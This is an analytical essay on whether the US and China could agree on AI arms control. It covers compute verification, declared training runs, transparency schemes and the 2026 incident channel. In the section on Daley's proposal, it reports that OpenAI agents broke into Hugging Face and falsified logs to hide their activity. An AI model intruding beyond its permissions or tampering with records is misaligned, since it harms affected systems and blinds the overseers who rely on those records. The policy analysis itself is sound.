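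Baker compares this scheme's demands with what states have accepted for nuclear weapons. Nearly all states disclose where their nuclear energy plants are, and the superpowers told each other where they based nuclear weapons, so disclosing the locations of data centres has precedents. His rough estimate is that inspections would cost no more than nuclear ones. The best nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, though outsiders might never hear of a well-hidden violation. Weaker systems missed secret plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria.

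His optimism depends on engineers finding secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and on governments setting up a limited system that they can later expand. In 2023, he also thought governments would accept less inspection for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI risks lower priority.

The first preparation is incomplete. Daley cites research that reduced leaks of information in six limited verification tasks, but says nobody knows whether such methods would protect secrets from a hostile state. A monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise compute, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading company organises its training. AI tools that help the monitor find violations in the records would also help it find secrets. China's effort to make its own chips adds a further difficulty, because Washington could require logging mechanisms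 only in American chips.

Monitoring chips also addresses only part of Vaynman and Volpe's argument. Inspectors could see that a training run was large without knowing whether a bank or an army would use the model. They could therefore verify a limit on all large runs, but not a limit on military models alone. A general limit would also hold back the civilian economy, which gives governments strong reasons to refuse it.

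### How efficiency weakens the signal

Monitoring large training runs works only while developers need such runs to build the most capable models. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 400 units of compute to train, and an agreement covers runs above 100 units. If developers halve the compute they need each year, the same ability takes 50 units after three years and falls outside the agreement. Negotiators could lower the threshold to 40, but inspectors would then have to cover many smaller data centres that do ordinary work.

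Dasdan gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in early 2025 matched leading models at reasoning with what he calls "orders-of-magnitude greater training efficiency". His source is DeepSeek itself, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but even a smaller gain would weaken a fixed limit.

Developers can also make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer each time someone uses it. Daley notes that this can add new abilities without a new training run. The extra computing still needs chips, but to outsiders it looks like ordinary customer use, and a company can spread it over many data centres.

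A finding reported in November 2026 suggests that advanced chips still matter. Researchers found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models that anyone can download, suggesting that the developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*. If the researchers are right, the export controls failed to keep these chips from Chinese developers, who may have smuggled them in or used them abroad. But the finding also implies that the developers wanted the best chips even though training had become more efficient. It also suggests that a finished model can carry traces of the hardware used to train it, which inspectors could compare with a developer's claims. This would work only until developers learned to remove or fake the traces.

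Chips and data centres give outsiders more to observe than Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, so verification still applies to general-purpose AI, though in a different form. It could support an agreement that governments revised often, but a limit fixed for decades, as in many weapons treaties, would soon become meaningless.

### Two comparisons with earlier agreements

Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about AI agreements than Dasdan is, although both draw on the history of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues study the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Biological Weapons Convention. They conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technical staff who can keep up with the field, and benefits for members, such as help with peaceful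 uses.

In a preliminary paper written with AI assistance, Dasdan treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each developer does better by racing ahead whatever the others do, though all would be better off if everyone slowed down. He then compares AI with earlier weapons on eight dimensions and finds it worse on every one.

| Dimension | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
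|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Limited | High | Extreme |
| Civilian and military uses | Partly separable | Separable by level of enrichment | Inseparable |
| Verification | Facilities are observable | Materials are observable | Software is not observable |
| Reputation | Taboo | Stigma | Prestige |
| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional arms | Conventional arms | None |
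| Time to prepare | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Motives | Military | Military | Military and economic |

The two papers disagree most about verification, partly because they consider inspecting different things. Dasdan looks at software, which a developer can copy instantly and train in secret. Wasil and colleagues also consider data centres and chips that could alert an international authority to unauthorised use. Dasdan accepts that specialised hardware is easier to detect than software, but he expects more efficient training to make hardware controls less useful. His table leaves out this intermediate position.

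Dasdan's table also makes earlier weapons look easier to control than they were. It classes both chemical and biological weapons as observable, but the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union's secret biological programme employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues, and outsiders learned its extent only from defectors. The entry for nuclear technology is also too favourable, because the same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He is more convincing on prestige and on the mixture of economic and military motives, where AI differs from all three weapons.

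Dasdan offers the drone war in Ukraine as confirmation of his theory. Both armies went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite earlier international talks on weapons. But Russia and Ukraine had no agreement on drones to break, and the behavior of two countries at war is weak evidence of what rivals at peace might accept. Dasdan also names events that would refute his theory, including a verified pause of at least a year by the main developers and an enforced worldwide cap on compute. Neither has happened, but this could also have a simpler explanation, which is that governments want AI more than they fear it.

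Wasil and colleagues ask how to design an agreement that states already want, whereas Dasdan asks whether states would want to keep one. Both chose weapons on which states had reached some agreement, so neither can say much about why talks on other technologies failed. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to accept more intrusive inspection if they see more danger. The reaction to Iraq's nuclear programme supports this, but the American rejection of biological inspections in 2001 suggests that danger alone may not be enough.

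### Verdict on each factor

| Factor | Weapon precedent | Verdict for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | In 1925, importing states refused to ask producers' governments for permission to buy arms | Carries over in a wider form: states want their own chips and models for economic as well as military reasons |
| Export interests | Nuclear suppliers held back plants that could help a buyer threaten them | Carries over in a weaker form: the main restricted customer is also the seller's main rival |
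| Dual role | The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons, and each can veto amendments | Carries over, altered: two states lead, but companies hold the technology |
| Usefulness | Armies gave up gas but kept tanks | Carries over more strongly: the same models earn money and serve armed forces, though some uses are cheap to give up |
| Stigma | Gas and landmines became disgraceful to use | Fails so far for the technology as a whole; could still apply to particular uses |
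| Verification | States inspect nuclear plants but not biological laboratories | Carries over, altered: outsiders can detect large training runs but not their purpose, and more efficient computing weakens the signal |

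## Whether a transparency-only agreement on AI is realistic

The argument that states will settle for transparency about AI has four steps:

1. Limits on AI are hard to verify.
2. The major producers resist binding limits.
3. Reporting costs them less than a limit would.
4. They will therefore accept an agreement that requires only reporting.

In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) reached a similar conclusion about military AI. They thought a new multilateral treaty was unlikely in the near future, given the technology's civilian uses, the range of companies and governments involved, and the political climate. They expected more from "softer" tools and suggested, for example, that governments publish their own rules on how armed forces use AI to support decisions.

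Many limits on AI would be hard to verify, although outsiders can detect large training runs. A transparency-only agreement has the same problem, because if nobody can tell whether a state has kept to a limit, nobody can tell whether its reports are true. States can also agree to a ban despite poor verification, as they did when they banned biological weapons without inspectors.

The argument therefore also depends on a false report doing less harm than a broken limit. If two states promise not to train models above a certain size and one cheats, the honest state ends up with weaker models. If both promise only to report and one lies, the honest state has given away some information but can still train whatever it likes. This is a good reason for states that distrust each other to prefer reporting.

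President Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet the United States and China have accepted some limits on what AI may do. In November 2024 they agreed to keep it out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In Shenzhen two years later, Trump and Xi agreed that people should always take part in military decisions. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

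The leading states resist limits on how capable their models may be more than they resist limits in general. Their two promises also show that governments have an alternative to both binding limits and reporting, because they can promise to restrain themselves without disclosing anything.

How much a state loses by reporting depends on what it reports, though the third step assumes the loss is small. A government that publishes last year's tank imports tells its rivals about weapons it already has. If it announces a large training run in advance, it tells them about an ability it does not yet have and gives them time to respond. Reporting an accident can also hurt a state, because explaining how an AI agent broke into a network may mean describing a method of attack that still works. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks whether any incident channel survives will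 depend on how well it protects sensitive information, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the first three steps, because a government may object less to reporting than to a limit and still refuse to report. Most states would give up almost nothing by reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms, yet fewer than half do so. The argument supports the narrower claim that if the leading states ever make an agreement about the capabilities of AI models, it is more likely to require reports than to set a cap.

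### Who reports to whom

Discussions of AI transparency often mix up three kinds of reporting:

- **Public reporting:** a company publishes information about its models for anyone to read.
- **Regulatory reporting:** a company gives information to a government, which may keep it secret.
- **Interstate reporting:** one government tells another what it, or the companies under its authority, are doing.

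Only reporting between states resembles the arms registers. A country can have strict rules for reporting to its public and regulators without reassuring a rival, because the rival cannot be sure that companies told their government everything or that military projects follow the same rules.

| Scheme | Who tells whom | What they disclose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD framework for the G7's Hiroshima Process | Companies to the public | Answers to questions on how they manage AI risks | Running since February 2025; voluntary |
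| EU duties for general-purpose models | Companies to regulators, and partly to the public | Technical documents, serious incidents, a public summary of training data | Duties began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |
| California's frontier AI law | Companies to the public and the state | Safety frameworks; serious incidents, usually within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
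| New York's RAISE Act | Companies to the public and the state | Similar matters; incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Mostly within each company | Findings of internal teams, outside auditors and board committees | Signed on 29 September 2026; voluntary; first deadline 31 December |
| UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Scientists to governments; governments in open discussion | Yearly assessments of AI; whatever governments choose to say | Created in August 2025; non-military uses only |
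| US–China incident channel | Government to government | Serious AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026; no published rules |

The European rules come closest to a declaration of training runs. A company has to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model's training passes 10²⁵ calculations, or once the company knows that it will. American and Chinese companies must comply if they offer the model in the EU. European officials can therefore learn about some large foreign models without an agreement with Washington or Beijing. But the rules exempt systems used only for military or national security purposes, the ones a rival would most want to know about.

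The White House accord hardly counts as a reporting agreement. On 3 December American officials and the signatories agreed dates for some of its commitments, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of the month each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep its models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company will aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by 31 January 2027. Apart from the announcement, these steps produce information for the company itself.

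The UN panel and dialogue bring governments together but do not require them to disclose anything. The incident channel is therefore the only interstate disclosure scheme in the table, and it has only two members.

### The incident channel and the November exchange

American and Chinese officials began formal talks on AI risks in Switzerland in 2024. According to four attendees cited by the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. Both governments became more interested in the spring of 2026, after the American developer Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

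On 25 September the White House announced the incident channel and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" according to the American text and "in November 2026" according to the Chinese text. The Americans call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese commerce ministry said a first round had already taken place in September during trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

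It is unclear whether the promised exchange took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), and China pledged more cooperation on AI in its account of the summit, so in a loose sense the two governments met their deadline. But they had also planned a separate meeting of officials for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, and there is no confirmation that it went ahead.

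The channel's rules are also unclear. The Greek site InfoCom pointed out that the September announcement gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents the governments would report or what they would share. In November, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking whether the text defined an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel.

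Suppose an American AI agent accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's network. The developer has to notice and tell the American government, the government has to decide that the case is serious enough to pass on, and it then has to alert Beijing. If each stage has an 80 per cent chance of working, the warning arrives only about half the time. Even when it does, Beijing has to believe that the break-in was an accident.

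According to Triolo, both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California already has one, but its reports go to a state office. In the commentary *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, expected the November talks to cover a shared system for grading risks, deadlines for notification and consequences for failing to notify. These terms would make the channel far more demanding than the September announcement described.

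A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer precedent than the UN Register. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. The agreement did not limit weapons or require either government to publish what weapons it had. The AI channel also covers events rather than capabilities, which makes it easier to accept, but neither government can use it to learn how far the other has advanced.

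### Daley's case for declared training runs

In August 2026 Daley examined a more ambitious arrangement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run that used more than an agreed amount of compute on the chips the agreement covered. The agreement would not limit the size of runs, but an undeclared run above the threshold would be a breach.

National laws would require AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run by both states would receive narrow extracts from these records and compare them with lists of chips and other evidence. If it found a mismatch, the secretariat could ask for access to a site under agreed restrictions. The two states would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and how to respond, for example by increasing inspections or suspending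 access to each other's markets.

Daley treats this as a test case rather than a plan. He assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress, and he leaves out the other countries whose chips and cloud services either government could use to avoid the rules. The case is still useful because it separates monitoring from limits. It differs in most respects from an unverified register, such as a hypothetical scheme in which governments would report their chips and large training runs once a year.

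| | Unverified AI register | Daley's case |
|---|---|---|
| When states report | After the year ends | Before each large run |
| Who checks | Nobody, except by comparing reports | A joint secretariat |
| What happens after a false report | Embarrassment, if anyone notices | Agreed consequences |
| What rivals learn | Whatever each government chooses to disclose | Declared facts, plus whatever they can infer from the records |

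An unverified AI register would also be open to the complaint that importers made in 1925, because other governments could check a country's chip imports against customs records but could not check the chips that China makes and uses at home.

Daley's arrangement would solve this only if Chinese chips kept records that both sides trusted. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026 tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Records used for verification would therefore have to withstand tampering by the AI systems as well as by the state and the company.

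### How better analysis can prevent a deal

Records that look harmless can reveal a lot if someone collects them for long enough. Daley suggests that a series of aggregate reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of idle or broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst who adds data on power use, satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers could estimate when the next model will be ready.

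Better analysis finds more violations but also more secrets, and invented figures can illustrate how this affects a deal. Suppose the monitoring state wants at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run, and the monitored state will accept a loss of secrets worth at most 4 units.

| Records shared | Detection with present tools (%) | Secrets lost with present tools | Detection with better tools (%) | Secrets lost with better tools |
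|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute used | 50 | 1 | 65 | 2 |
| Totals and chip lists | 80 | 3 | 90 | 5 |
| Full activity logs | 95 | 6 | 98 | 9 |

With present tools, the two states can agree to share totals and chip lists. With better tools, the chip lists reveal too much and totals alone detect too little, so the states can't agree on anything.

The monitored state may refuse even before the better tools exist, because its rival can store the records and analyse them again in five years. The monitored state therefore has to count the loss from sharing chip lists as 5 today. Requiring the secretariat to delete records after checking them would bring the loss back to 3, as long as the monitored state believed that nobody had kept a copy.

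Better analysis doesn't always have this effect. If it raised detection to 80 per cent using totals alone, the states could agree to share less than before. The outcome depends on whether the tools improve faster at finding violations or at finding secrets, and nobody has measured this for AI. Daley is right that better monitoring can make a deal harder to reach, but he does not show that it usually does.

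He also expects politics to make the problem worse. A state that fears spying restricts access to its records, leaving its rival less certain. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country can then demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States asked for seven. Daley observes that neither number came from a scientific calculation. Gallagher found in her history of nuclear verification that officials were deciding how much doubt to tolerate.

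Daley's main remedy is a design requirement he calls "filterability". Monitors should receive only the answer to the question the agreement asks, such as whether a run exceeded the threshold, and the monitored state should be able to check what they collected and kept. He also wants experts to test possible systems before governments commit to positions, and to publish how often the systems fail without explaining how to evade them. He does not claim that this would stop all leaks, and a rival's intelligence services could still combine the answers with other information.

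### Why the leader might refuse

Daley's point that a leader has little reason to give advance warning applies only if the leader expects its lead to last. Suppose two states are racing towards a breakthrough, and the leader has a 70 per cent chance of reaching it first. If leads do not last, the winner gains 1, while the loser spends 6 on an emergency effort to catch up. The leader's expected result is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 6 = −1.1, and the trailing state's is −3.9. If mutual declarations would remove the surprise and cost each state 0.5, both should sign.

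Now suppose the first state to reach the breakthrough stays ahead permanently, gaining 20 while the other loses 20. Without declarations, the leader's expected result is +8 and the trailing state's is −8. The trailing state would declare its runs if the leader did the same, but the leader would lose its expected gain of 8 and another 0.5 from making the declarations.

American officials want to keep their country's lead but may not expect it to be permanent. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up (VOA). If both governments saw the race this way, each would have some reason to want warning of the other's advances.

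Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research centre, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk, according to The Straits Times. This is compatible with Daley's argument because the current talks would give away little of the lead. Confidence could make the American government more willing to report failures through incident reports but less willing to declare training runs, which would reveal its progress.

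### Objections to reporting without limits

The most obvious objection is that governments would report selectively. A state could declare the runs of its commercial developers and omit those of its armed forces, and each entry in its report would still be true. Outsiders might notice a huge undeclared data centre, so this worry applies most to smaller military projects. Daley's secretariat could help only if governments showed it lists of all their covered chips, including those held by their armed forces.

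Reporting can also become less complete over time. The definition of a tank has hardly changed since the UN Register began, but developers may soon train a dangerous model with less compute than the agreed threshold. Two governments can lower a threshold faster than 190 can, but either could refuse, especially if its own developers had just learned to work below the old one. Participation may be more reliable between two rivals than in a worldwide register, because Washington would notice at once if Beijing stopped reporting, while hardly anyone notices when one small state fails to file with the UN.

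A more serious objection is that governments may use reporting as a substitute for restraint. A leader facing calls for limits can point to the talks and promise to see how they go. In September Trump agreed to the alert system but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*. He had already opposed guardrails, though, so the alert system probably did not replace a limit he would otherwise have accepted. The danger is greater when a limit is achievable, as it was when military powers steered talks on napalm and cluster bombs into a forum they could control.

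Defenders of reporting reply that it prepares for later limits. Before states can cap training runs, they have to agree how to count a run that a company splits between three data centres, or a new model that it builds from an old one. Years of reports would force them to settle such questions. Daley cites an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions. Negotiators later used these methods in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He accepts that AI developers move too fast for preparation to take that long again. The example also shows that political agreement can come long after the technical preparation.

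Warning is a more immediate benefit, provided it comes early enough. If monitors discover an undeclared training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, they can no longer prevent it. A yearly register would nearly always reveal such a run too late. Daley therefore wants checks during training and a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, describes a crisis in which this could matter. If AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the breach was not a deliberate attack. Officials who already knew their counterparts would at least know whom to call and what evidence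 might persuade them.

The 2024 talks give this reply some support. They began badly, yet the two governments reached their understanding on nuclear command later that year. But the contacts lapsed when the American administration changed and the officials who had formed the habit left office.

### The case for aiming higher

Reporting makes other states safer only if they can act on the information. A country that learns of its neighbour's new tanks can buy anti-tank weapons or look for allies. If the danger is that a developer loses control of a very capable model, other governments can learn from a declaration when the danger will arise, but the declaration does nothing to reduce it. They need the developer to test the model properly, or to delay training it until proper tests are possible.

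Some proposals follow this reasoning. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese news site Caixin, argues that China and the US should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Bessent has said he expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which could be a first step towards common requirements. US Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause the development of advanced AI and ban superintelligence (VOA).

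Daley's arrangement also makes a cap look more realistic. If a secretariat can detect undeclared runs above 100 units of compute, it can use much of the same evidence to enforce a ban on all runs above that size. Two states that had accepted the arrangement would already have accepted much of the intrusion that a verified limit requires. A cap would probably need better detection, because a state that secretly broke it could gain an advantage that its honest rival had given up. Even so, much of the remaining obstacle would be governments' desire for larger models, which stronger evidence of danger could weaken.

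A government that wants a cap on AI can also end up without one if it asks only for reports. The organisers of the landmine ban avoided this by committing to a ban in advance. But they could go ahead without the great powers, whereas an AI cap without the United States or China would leave out the developers it most needs to cover.

### The case for expecting no agreement

Each government has reasons to doubt the other's motives. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A proposal to declare training runs could also look like a trap, since it would show American officials how well their chip controls were working. In the same May 2026 report, the policy researcher Aalok Mehta found "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with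 China on governing AI. The September announcement shows that he underestimated their willingness to talk. However, it didn't commit either government to revealing its progress.

McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations between the two governments allow. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Both judgements fit what the governments have agreed to so far, which is to report failures, exchange views and keep people involved in military decisions. None of this requires either government to show the other its most advanced work.

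Even these modest arrangements depend on other disputes. The AI dialogue takes place within the trade talks, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China left the talks on Middle Eastern arms sales in 1992 because of an American aircraft deal with Taiwan, and a new round of chip controls could lead it to leave the AI dialogue too.

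However, the prediction of no agreement at all is too strong. Both governments gain from knowing whether a cyberattack was an accident, most of all when relations are bad, so a working channel for reporting incidents is realistic if they can agree on what to report. An agreement to declare training runs is much less likely while American leaders treat their lead as something to protect. A worldwide register of compute would need support from many governments that do not report their tanks.
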